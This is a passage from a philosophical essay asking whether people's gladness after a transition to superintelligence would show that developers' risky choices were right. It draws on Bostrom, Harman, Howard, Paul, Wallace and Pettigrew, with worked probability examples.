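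Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. Luck still affects who pays damages, since a careless driver who hits nobody has no victim to sue him. Großmann thinks people should likewise judge AI systems by standards they set in advance. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, nobody would have thought it had misbehaved. A critic who went only by results could reverse that judgment decades later if transformers had led to disaster.

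Even people who accept the legal standard find it hard to apply. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions by a city. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not taking them. Survivors of a successful AI transition would tend to make the opposite error and judge the gamble too leniently. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students everything doctors had known when they decided to operate, and also told them how the patients fared. The students who were asked agreed that the result shouldn't matter, but they still rated the decisions more highly when the patients did well. The world has already survived at least one gamble on this scale, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war at between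 one in three and even, and his admirers remember the crisis as his greatest achievement.

### How the more dangerous path can pass

Suppose eight billion people can reach the benefits of superintelligence by one of two paths. The fast path has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone at once. The slow path cuts that chance to 2 per cent but takes about thirteen years, during which a tenth of the people alive today die of other causes. An average person's chance of reaching the benefits is 80 per cent on the fast path and 0.9 × 0.98, or 88.2 per cent, on the slow one. Suppose also that everyone who reaches the benefits endorses what happened.

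| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of reaching the benefits | 80% | 88.2% |
| Expected deaths before then | 1.6 billion | 944 million |
| Chance of passing if any death blocks unanimity | 80% | 0% |
| Chance of passing if only survivors count and there must be some | 80% | 98% |

If deaths block unanimity, a developer who wanted the best chance of passing the test would choose the fast path, even though it kills more people on average. Somebody is certain to lose on the slow path, which is enough to fail, while on the fast path everyone wins or loses together, so there is a good chance that nobody loses. Counting only survivors favours the slow path here, but only because it leaves out the 800 million people who died waiting.

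The survivors of the fast path could not tell from their survival how dangerous it had been. Suppose a woman thought beforehand that the risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Geoffrey Irving (2026), for example, defends the higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all at about 50 per cent. If the woman survives, the probability that the lower figure was right rises only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent. She would still have to accept a one in three chance that the developers had taken a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone.

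The averages in the table also don't show the conflict between young and old. The slow path improves a person's chances only if her risk of dying during the delay is below about 18 per cent. A 75-year-old with an even chance of living another thirteen years has a 49 per cent chance of reaching the benefits on the slow path, compared with 80 per cent on the fast one. So even if everyone agreed about the risks, neither path would give everyone a better chance.

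### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk in developing superintelligence. He thinks the gamble is more like dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades. His argument depends on what people can expect beforehand, so the outcome would neither prove nor refute it.

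His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

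Bostrom then allows developers to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a tenth of its current level each year. The best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. In both cases, developers launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of waiting would then cut the risk by roughly 2 percentage points, but deaths from other causes during that year would roughly offset the gain.

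The second half of that comparison depends on a questionable simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, starting now. That would be 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day implies about 62 million. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a wait of a few years than the model assumes. With realistic death rates, the same formula gives a wait of about ten years instead of eight months.

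The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If the risk is 50 per cent and research can't reduce it, adding this discount changes the model's best option from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom's later models assume that researchers will make safety progress fastest once they have a finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, although he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

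Bostrom's original reasoning favours the slow path in the example above. The fast path gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 more years, while the slow path gives them about 1,235, not counting the years they live while waiting. So if deaths block unanimity, the endorsement test can favour a gamble that is worse even by Bostrom's reasoning, which is famous for tolerating risk.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. If deaths block unanimity, the certain loss always fails the endorsement test, while the risk of extinction passes four times in five. This ranking is perverse. Anyone who wants humanity to continue would probably think the risk of extinction much worse, because the certain loss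 leaves 6.4 billion people alive.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being rather than their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Refusing such a gamble can be rational. According to the abstract of a 2023 article by Johanna Thoma on PhilArchive, a growing number of decision theorists think that rational people can agree on the value of every outcome and still differ in how much risk they will take.

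A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom generally replies to such criticism that he doesn't consider the interests of existing people the whole of ethics, but thinks it useful to work out separately what those interests imply. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) is less guarded, arguing in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause would probably scare off the investors on whom progress depends.

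### When everyone agrees beforehand

If everyone agreed to a gamble in advance, it would be a Pareto improvement ex ante, by people's own estimates of their prospects, but not ex post if anyone lost.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the economist Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that unanimous agreement has no authority when people reach it for different reasons, even if each person's reasoning is faultless. He calls this spurious unanimity. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

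Suppose two countries can either share superintelligence or race for it. Sharing is worth 0 to each, winning the race 10, and losing it −20. If each government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each values the race at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so both prefer to race. But racing is worthwhile only for a country whose chance of winning is above two thirds, and the two countries can't both have a chance that high. One way to exclude cases like this is to respect an agreement only if some single set of probabilities would lead everyone to it, since no such set would lead both countries to race.

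People with opposite values and opposite beliefs can also favor the same choice, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) explains. Imagine a nurse who wants superintelligence because she is sure that people will control it and that it will cure her patients. Her brother wants it only because he is sure that machines will replace people, which he would welcome. If either convinced the other about what will happen, they would no longer both want it.

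This kind of disagreement also limits Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem behind it fails when people have different beliefs. Some of the difficulty remains even when everyone considers the same set of probabilities possible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a version of the Pareto principle can still conflict with respecting people's tastes in that case.

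Asking for endorsement afterwards has an advantage here. By then the countries know who won, and the nurse and her brother know whether people stayed in control, so they can't all be pleased with what happened. But Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can occur even without uncertainty. One person might endorse the transition because it made his country more devout, while his neighbour endorses it because it gave her the means to leave.

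Unanimity beforehand can be misleading even when people share all their beliefs. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children who will go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both children with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second would preserve one child's excellent sight (utility 1) and leave the other severely impaired (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to keep excellent sight, so his expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, and a guardian thinking only of him would choose it.

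But Teresa knows that the second medicine will leave one child badly off. If she knew whether that child would be Adam or Bill, she would choose the first medicine in either case, because she gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose the first medicine now, since she already knows that she would choose it with full information.

They took up the problem partly because of a US task force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have prevented some early deaths.

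The same reasoning counts against an AI transition that improves everyone's prospects but is certain to ruin somebody. It does not count against the fast path. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument has no bearing when everyone's fortunes are perfectly correlated, as they are if AI either kills everyone or saves everyone. Teresa can't know in advance what she would decide if fully informed, because she would take the fast path if it was going to work and refuse it if it wasn't.

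Agreements between people with different beliefs can also become very lopsided over time. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and he and Stuart Russell developed the result in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Suppose two parties share an AI system but have different goals and make different predictions. They want a policy that is efficient ex ante, so that no other policy would improve one party's prospects, by its own estimate, without worsening the other's. If the system can choose between policies at random, any efficient policy maximises

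w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, where each party's expected utility uses its own probabilities. Writing this as a sum over every possible history h gives

Σ [w₁P₁(h)u₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)u₂(h)].

After some events have happened, the system multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that party had given to those events, so the party that predicted better gains influence. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist start with equal weights, and the system faces three safety tests. The optimist gives it an 80 per cent chance of passing each test and the pessimist gives it 20 per cent, regardless of the other results. If it passes all three, the optimist's goals count 64 times as much as the pessimist's (0.8³/0.2³).

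Both parties would have accepted this arrangement, because each expected to be the one who gained. But the pessimist now has almost no influence over a system he helped set up, and he may well think the agreement was a mistake. An arrangement that was efficient beforehand can therefore make unanimous endorsement afterwards less likely. If the parties had started with the same beliefs, their relative weights would never have changed, so they have good reason to share evidence before they sign.

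### Looking back from every branch

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed judging a choice before making it by imagining how it would look in retrospect from the end of each major course events might take, a method he called hypothetical retrospection. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, explain it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who wins the toss has nothing to regret. Someone who loses is disappointed, but can still defend having taken a good chance of something far better than an apple. Someone who takes the apple has to admit passing up that chance, so the coin toss is the better choice.

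Regretting a decision in this sense means finding a flaw in it, whatever the person feels. The parent at the slot machines could not offer the coin-tosser's defence, because the odds were bad and the money was for the child's education. Under hypothetical retrospection, that bet is therefore wrong even if it wins, though not every gamble is wrong.

Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a computer program. A user lists the available actions, the branches each might lead to and the probability of each event. The user also sorts outcomes into ranked classes, and any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one. If holidays rank above apples, for example, no number of apples is worth a holiday. The user can also list forbidden states, such as having gambled. They tested the program on an imaginary automated library with a theory that judges actions by their consequences,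 with another that forbids certain actions outright, and with both together.

Using ranked classes for the AI transition would be dangerous. If human survival were in a class above individual lives, no number of people dying while they waited for advanced AI could outweigh even a tiny further reduction in the risk of extinction, so developers might have to wait forever.

Hansson's original procedure handles the two paths better than an actual survey could, because it includes the outcome in which nobody is left to answer. If the fast path ended in extinction, the developers would have to justify taking a 20 per cent risk when waiting would have cut it to 2 per cent. On the slow path, they could justify the delay to a young person who died waiting, because it had given her the better chance. But most of those who died would be old, like the 75-year-old whose chance fell from 80 per cent to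 49 per cent, and they would have a serious complaint.

Neither path is then beyond reproach in every branch. Kolker and colleagues explain that in such cases the procedure recommends the action that is most acceptable in its most probable branches. This could favour the fast path again, because its most probable branch is the one in which everybody lives. That depends on how the survivors would judge the decision. They would have no complaint if they went by the result, but if they went by what the developers knew, they could object to the risk while being glad to be alive, as Howard's child can keep the money and still think the bet was wrong.

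## Does being glad afterwards show that the choice was right?

People can be glad of a bad decision because they were lucky, or because they came to love the people and the lives it brought them. A few decades after a transition to advanced AI, almost every survivor will love something that would not exist without it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown why this kind of gladness is poor evidence that the original choice was right.

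### A paper, a child and the same argument

Harman (2009) begins *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and people also use it for large decisions, such as which job to take.

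She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and grow up among hearing people. But the parents have deaf friends who value their lives and don't wish that a doctor had cured them as babies. If Stevie grows up deaf, his parents will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had turned out utterly different. They will be glad they refused the implant, so apparently they should refuse it. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could similarly argue that she should conceive now, because she will love the child and won't wish she had waited.

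The girl's argument seems plainly bad, yet it has the same form as the argument about the paper. Some gladness is worthless because it is unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, as when a drug makes someone delighted with their terrible choices. But a mother who is glad her son exists is not being unreasonable, and she need not be mistaken about any facts.

Harman suggests that a principle she calls Reflection for Desires might underlie all these arguments. Roughly, if you can tell that you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be at least as well informed and as good a judge as you are now, you should prefer it already. You can use the principle only once you have settled on a choice, because otherwise you can't predict what you will prefer. The principle would therefore be tempting to a company that had already committed to building superintelligence.

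The principle is modelled on one about belief, a version of which Bas van Fraassen stated in 1984. In symbols, where A is any claim and r is a degree of confidence,

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Suppose a woman knows that tomorrow, after reading her test results, she will reasonably be 90 per cent confident that she has an infection. She should treat her later self as an expert and be 90 per cent confident today.

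Harman replies that preferences differ from beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change from day to day, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change because people come to love someone new. The teenage mother's love for her son makes it reasonable for her, at thirty, to prefer the past in which he was born. At fourteen she has no son to love, and she can see that waiting would be much better. Similarly, the parents' love for the adult Stevie gives them no reason to refuse the implant for a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

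On Harman's view, a person can reasonably prefer what happened even when she knows that the alternative would have been better. The teenage mother may grant that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish her son away. Harman's strongest claim is that people can reasonably prefer a past that was worse in every way they should care about. The mother's case doesn't support this claim, because her son would never have existed if she had waited, so waiting would not have been better for him. Stevie would have existed either way, so his parents' preference does support it if hearing would have given him a much better life. Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, which many deaf people reject.

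The argument about the paper holds because whatever makes working the better choice will also make her glad she worked. Harman thinks that being glad is usually good evidence that the choice was right, but not when the person can see that her gladness will be unreasonable, or will come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

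Love and changed identity would affect nearly everyone after an AI transition. A court interpreter might lose her job to an AI system in 2029 and, by 2050, be running a clinic with a husband she met while retraining. She wouldn't see herself in the retired interpreter she could have become, or want to trade places with her. None of this bears on whether AI companies acted rightly in 2029.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman imagines a woman who says that she should not have had a child as a teenager but is glad that she did. By "glad", Harman means that she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. This is weaker than endorsing her decision, which the woman would not do. If everyone distinguished the two this clearly, attachment to the outcome would do little harm to the endorsement test.

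Many people who are glad of something conclude that it was for the best. Harman proposes asking them for their reasons. If a mother's main reason for thinking her life went better is that she would not otherwise have had her son, her answer is weak evidence about whether the choice was right. Her answer is stronger evidence if she has weighed what she gained and lost against the life she would have had. A survey about the transition would therefore need to record why people endorsed it as well as whether they did.

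### Deciding for somebody else

A company that builds superintelligence decides for everyone else, so its argument would be "you'll be glad I did it". Howard examines this version of the argument, mostly in decisions that parents make for their children. She replaces consent with endorsement in Dworkin's idea of future-oriented consent, and identifies four reasons for relying on what a child will later endorse.

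Appealing to a child's later gladness fits what parents already do when they insist on piano lessons or unfamiliar food. It also depends on the child's own attitudes, which is useful when reasonable people disagree about what is good for her. Parents can use it even when they can't imagine the child's future, because they can ask people who have lived a similar life, as hearing parents can ask deaf adults. It also allows parents to make a permissible choice that isn't the best one for the child. Howard describes a deaf single mother who concludes that a cochlear implant might benefit her son most. Experts advise speaking at home to a child with an implant, but she has good reasons to use only sign language, so it seems reasonable for her to decide against the implant.

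Some of these advantages would carry over to the AI transition, where people disagree about what would be good for them. But no society has been through the change, so there is nobody to ask. Howard also focuses on parents partly to avoid the question of whether the person deciding has the authority to decide, which an AI company can't avoid.

Her main counterexample is a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling about one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns. The old man went on television in Paris to explain why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, he said, "my father, bless him, broke my legs" so that he would walk comically. He seems to have endorsed this completely, as his father could have predicted, but it was still obviously wrong to break his legs.

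Howard objects that the father considered only one future. That he caused his son's approval is not enough to discredit it, since parents shape their children's values all the time. For each choice, the father has to ask whether his son would approve and whether that approval would be trustworthy. He does not have to work out which choice would make his son gladder, because the son's values would differ between the two futures. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to doubt his approval. With broken legs, he might have been glad only because he was making the best of the few careers left to him. The comparison therefore favours leaving his legs alone.

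When Howard applies the same test to Stevie, it doesn't settle the choice, because Stevie would reasonably be glad whichever choice his parents made. They have to decide on other grounds, and one choice may still be wrong. Stevie's future attitudes could justify a choice if he would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative.

Harman and Howard disagree about deafness itself. Harman thinks parents should choose the implant, because the distinctive experiences of deafness do not outweigh the ways it limits a life. Howard thinks parents who refuse the implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason, and that "we'll be glad we chose the implant" is just as bad an argument.

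They also disagree about how much gladness proves in general. Harman thinks it is evidence unless something discredits it, and that attachment does. Howard thinks it is no evidence until somebody has considered the alternatives, but she doesn't rule it out because of attachment. She argues that if attachment always ruled it out, parents couldn't use it to justify piano lessons or anything else that helps form a child's character. She adds that the argument about the paper works only because we assume Harman would have regretted going to the film. If Harman had been choosing between the paper and an evening with an old friend, she might have been glad either way.

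Howard seems to be right that the comparison is essential, and a little probability shows why. Let R mean that the transition was right and E that a particular person endorses it afterwards. Then

P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)].

Suppose the transition is as likely to have been right as wrong. Suppose also that a person has a 95 per cent chance of endorsing it if it was right and 90 per cent if it was wrong, because people grow attached to their lives in both cases. Her endorsement then raises the probability that it was right from 50 to 51 per cent, while her refusal lowers it to 33 per cent. Asking millions of people won't solve the problem, because nobody knows how many would have endorsed a transition that was wrong.

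The same calculation supports Harman's suspicion of attachment. The more strongly people become attached to whatever happens, the closer the two chances of endorsement are, and the weaker their endorsement is as evidence that the choice was right.

### When people would endorse either transition

The table applies Howard's comparison to a fast transition and a slow one. Here, regretting a transition means preferring that the other one had happened, whatever one feels about it.

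| | After the slow transition, people endorse it | After the slow transition, people regret it |
|---|---|---|
| **After the fast transition, people endorse it** | Endorsement can't choose between them | Evidence for the fast one |
| **After the fast transition, people regret it** | Evidence for the slow one | Evidence for neither, and a reason to look for another course |

People would quite likely endorse either transition. If the transition had been slow, the interpreter might have kept her job until 2040, married a colleague and adopted two boys. She would not give up that life for a clinic by the sea, just as the woman with the clinic would not give up hers. In the notation used earlier, U(fast, slow) and U(slow, fast) could both equal 1. These verdicts are consistent because people with different attachments give them, but U can't then be a ranking of the two histories, since each would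 be better than the other. So even if everyone in 2060 endorsed a fast transition over a slow one, this would not show that the fast one had been the better choice.

On Harman's view, a person can choose wrongly even when she would be glad of either choice. The fourteen-year-old would be glad whether she conceived or waited, but Harman still thinks it would be unreasonable for her to conceive.

Comparing how strongly people feel doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. Mary knows that a fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad of it, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. The AI transition could produce a similar imbalance. People who were cured because the transition was fast would probably defend it strongly. If a slow transition had prevented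 a disaster, nobody would know whose lives it had saved, so nobody would feel as strongly about it.

Cases where people would endorse one transition and regret the other are more informative. Attachment biases people towards whatever happened, so if they regret the fast transition despite loving the lives it gave them, something else must outweigh that love. If they would also endorse the slow transition after living through it, that is a good reason to prefer it.

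It isn't a conclusive reason, because aversions may work like attachments in reverse. Harman leaves open whether a person could reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way she should care about. She considers torture but can't find a convincing case. An AI transition might supply one. Suppose the fast path saves more lives but includes a terrible year that survivors can't stop reliving. They might reasonably wish for the slow path while knowing that more people would have died on it.

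People who would regret both a fast and a slow transition are like Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, whom Howard uses as an example. Milo longs to be out of school when he is there and to be back when he is out, so his regrets favour neither choice. If everyone would regret both transitions, there may be a better course that nobody has considered, but people may also just want whatever they don't have.

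Researchers could survey only people who lived through the transition that happened, and would have to guess what the same people would have said after the alternative. If two countries adopted AI at different speeds, the answers from each could be a rough guide to what people in the other would have said at that speed. People who had moved between the two would be especially useful to survey.

Researchers could also ask survivors what they would advise a society that had not yet started. Harman's clear-headed mother is glad she had her son but wouldn't recommend teenage motherhood to anyone. This question would not entirely remove the effect of attachment, because people generalise from their own gladness. Some deaf adults argue that since they are rightly glad nobody cured them, nobody should cure deaf babies today. Harman thinks this repeats the parents' mistake, and citizens who were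 happy with their own AI transition could make the same mistake when urging another society to begin one.

### Affirming a life and what led to it

In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book on how people regard the past, Wallace (2016) argues that if we love someone or something, we are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for them to exist. He calls this the affirmation dynamic. To affirm a past event is to prefer that it happened, so that we would not change it even if we could. What he calls all-in regret includes the opposite preference, that the event had been otherwise.

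Wallace's argument doesn't apply to everything people are pleased about. In a 2014 review of *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel quotes Wallace's example of a parent whose carelessness starts a fire. The parent can celebrate the firefighter who saves the children and still regret the carelessness, since it would have been much better if neither the fire nor the rescue had happened. Similarly, a woman could admire the nurses who treated victims of an engineered virus without affirming the outbreak. But if she married a nurse she would otherwise never have met, and built her life around the marriage, Wallace's argument implies that her love would commit her to affirming the outbreak too.

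By 2080 this could be true of most people and most of what happened during the transition, including deaths. But Wallace doesn't think affirming a decision justifies it. If a friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport and the plane then crashes, you can't regret that he broke it, but he still should have kept it. So someone could affirm the whole transition in Wallace's sense and still truthfully say that it wasn't right.

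Wallace also rejects Williams's view that success could justify the painter who left his family for Tahiti. According to Wallace, the painter should be deeply ambivalent, because he wronged his wife and children and they still have a claim against him. The teenage mother's case is different because the main complaint against her choice belonged to her child, who is now attached to her own life and prefers it to never having lived. If an AI transition killed someone's child, the parents would be more like the painter's family. However well everyone else's lives had gone, the parents' complaint would give others a reason not to affirm the transition wholeheartedly.

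Wallace ends the book with what he calls a modest form of nihilism. He argues that, for all we know, loving anyone commits us to affirming atrocities without which that person would never have been born. Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a "statute of limitations", under which people can treat much of the past as given and confine affirmation and regret to what came after it. Nagel's view is more believable, although he doesn't explain where the cutoff should be. It might free people born in 2150 from having to affirm or regret the AI transition, but it would not free the people who carried it out.

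### Being glad of what came of a wrong

The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl survived Auschwitz and other camps and later wrote about the meaning people could find even there. In 1986 the philosopher James Woodward used Frankl's case to argue that the Nazis wronged him even if imprisonment enriched his character and understanding so much that his life was better overall than it would otherwise have been.

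Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, uses a similar, unnamed prisoner to answer the claim that people can legitimately complain about an act only if they wish it had not happened. Her prisoner values what he gained so much that he prefers his actual past to one in which the Nazis spared only him, but he can still wish that they had imprisoned nobody. Someone who suffered great hardship because of the AI transition might likewise be glad she went through it and still wish that nobody had.

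Harman thinks the Nazis wronged the prisoner partly because he didn't consent and partly because of what he suffered. Woodward and Harman both think that imprisoning him would have been wrong even if the Nazis had foreseen the benefits to him and acted for his sake. So an AI company could wrong people even if it correctly predicted that everyone would be glad afterwards.

Benefits can sometimes excuse a harm. Woodward wrote that it was "simply irrelevant" whether a harmful policy left its victim no worse off than any alternative would have. Harman thinks he went too far, since brutal army training may be permissible because of what soldiers gain from it. She finds it much easier to justify a harm that prevents a worse one of the same kind, such as when a surgeon cuts open a patient to remove an appendix that would have killed her.

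This distinction matters for Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to dangerous surgery. The comparison fits best when AI saves someone from a disease that would have killed her, although a surgeon would normally have asked her first. If AI instead destroys someone's livelihood and then makes her rich, the comparison fits badly. The money is an added benefit and doesn't protect her from a worse loss, so she could enjoy it, prefer her new life to the old one and still have a legitimate complaint.

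## What if the transition changes what people value?

Harman's teenage mother comes to love her child, but her principles could stay the same. A transition to advanced AI might change people's principles too. A man who believes in 2026 that adults should earn their living might, by 2056, find it strange to care about that. If he then endorses the transition, he will be judging it by standards that he once rejected and that the transition gave him.

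### The vampires' advice

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines a single, irreversible chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all become vampires. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, and they say life now has a purpose it never had before, although they can't explain it to a human. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because no human knows what it is like to be a vampire. Relying only on your friends' word also seems suspect to her, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

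Becoming a vampire combines two changes that can happen separately. Someone who tastes durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time learns something no description could have told her, but she still cares about the same things. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences or sense of who they are. A deaf man who gets a cochlear implant may go through both, since he finds out what hearing is like and may then want a different life from the one he built among deaf people.

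If people later approve of the transition because they have learned something, their judgment is better informed and deserves more trust than their earlier one. If they approve because they care about different things, it isn't obvious why their new values should take precedence over their old ones. Suppose a bus driver dreads losing her job to AI and ten years later is happy without it. She may have discovered that she can be useful to her neighbours in other ways, or she may have stopped caring about being useful, but a survey would record the same answer either way.

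Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Harman says she knew a great deal about motherhood beforehand from caring about a sister seven years younger and watching a close friend raise a baby. She also argues that people can rely on testimony about how valuable an experience is, even if they can't imagine having it. If everyone who had opened a mysterious box said it was wonderful and seemed to be living a more fulfilling life, it would be rational to open it. But nobody can give such testimony about the AI transition, so people have to draw on partial comparisons, such as retirement or emigration. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists moving to a new country as an example of a transformative experience, but emigrants can ask people who went before them, and many can go home.

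A change to a whole society also leaves hardly anyone unchanged to serve as a comparison. New parents have childless friends, but after the transition almost everyone who remembers the old way of life will have been living the new one for years. A few communities might refuse AI, as the Amish refuse much modern technology, but their members would be unusual and the world around them would still have changed. Paul's vampires used to be human, whereas people born after the transition will not have gone through a transformation. They will grow up with the new values and know as little about life in 2026 as humans know about being vampires.

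The transition may also have no single moment like the bite. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that transformations can be gradual and cumulative, and can be for the worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love. No single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, yet after decades together a couple may want things neither could have imagined at the start. A series of small handovers to AI systems could change people's values in the same way.

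### How technology changes moral views

Technology has changed people's moral views before. Until hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing too. Ventilators let doctors keep such a patient's heart and lungs going, so they had to decide whether the patient was still alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death.

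The contraceptive pill made it easier to separate sex from having children, and disapproval of sex before marriage declined in many countries over the following decades. Critics who warned in 1960 that the pill would loosen sexual morals were partly right by their own standards. Most people today don't see this as a loss, but they are judging the pill by views it helped spread.

In 2009 the philosophers Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink called this process techno-moral change. They proposed writing scenarios in which a technology and people's morals alter each other, and used an anti-obesity pill as their example. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra later distinguished changes in the choices people face, in their relationships and in how they perceive the world. AI could affect all of these. For example, once everybody has an AI companion to talk to at any hour, ringing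 a friend at three in the morning might come to seem selfish.

Anyone forecasting whether people will endorse the transition has to forecast their morals as well as their circumstances. Even a correct forecast of approval wouldn't show whether those morals had improved. People might approve of government by AI because they had found good reasons for it, or because they had lost interest in governing themselves.

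### Earlier and later selves

Suppose people can either stay as they are or go through a change that will alter what they value. Which option is better depends heavily on whose values count.

| | Worth to the present self | Worth to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Staying as they are | 6 | 6 |
| The change | 2 | 10 |

Staying is better by present values, and the change is better by later ones. To combine them, let w be the weight of the present self and 1 − w the weight of the later self. Then

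Staying = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Change = 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w.

The change wins only if w is below one half.

Some philosophers think that only a person's present desires give her reasons to act, which would make w equal to 1. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2019) illustrates this view with a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff. If he falls, he will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. But he doesn't care about that now, so the view implies that his future pain gives him no reason to be careful.

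David Sobel avoids this result with a principle that if someone will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Shemmer objects that this demands too much, because someone who foresees that he will lose all his intellectual interests and live for money would have to start working towards his future self's fortune. Shemmer thinks only some future reasons count in the present.

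The injured hiker would complain of pain, which his younger self would also hate if he felt it, while the future money-maker has new ideals that compete with the old ones. The same distinction applies to the AI transition. If people in 2056 find that the transition has left them lonely and frightened, that counts against it whatever anyone values today. But if they are content and no longer see the point of democracy, a democrat in 2026 can reasonably refuse to treat their contentment as good news.

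Derek Parfit described a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit a fortune and fears it may corrupt him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would give no weight to the approval of the rich man he becomes.

Relying on present values alone also has a serious drawback, because it protects present mistakes. Most Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by a society without established churches or obedient wives, and few people now think their objections should have settled the matter. But counting only later values would make any change count as a success if it left people satisfied enough, and it would reward developers for deliberately altering what people value.

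### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tries to give both sets of values some weight. He had spent more than a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. He compares a person to a university, which has past, present and future members, and thinks of the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but it should average the values of all the selves. In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

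V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a).

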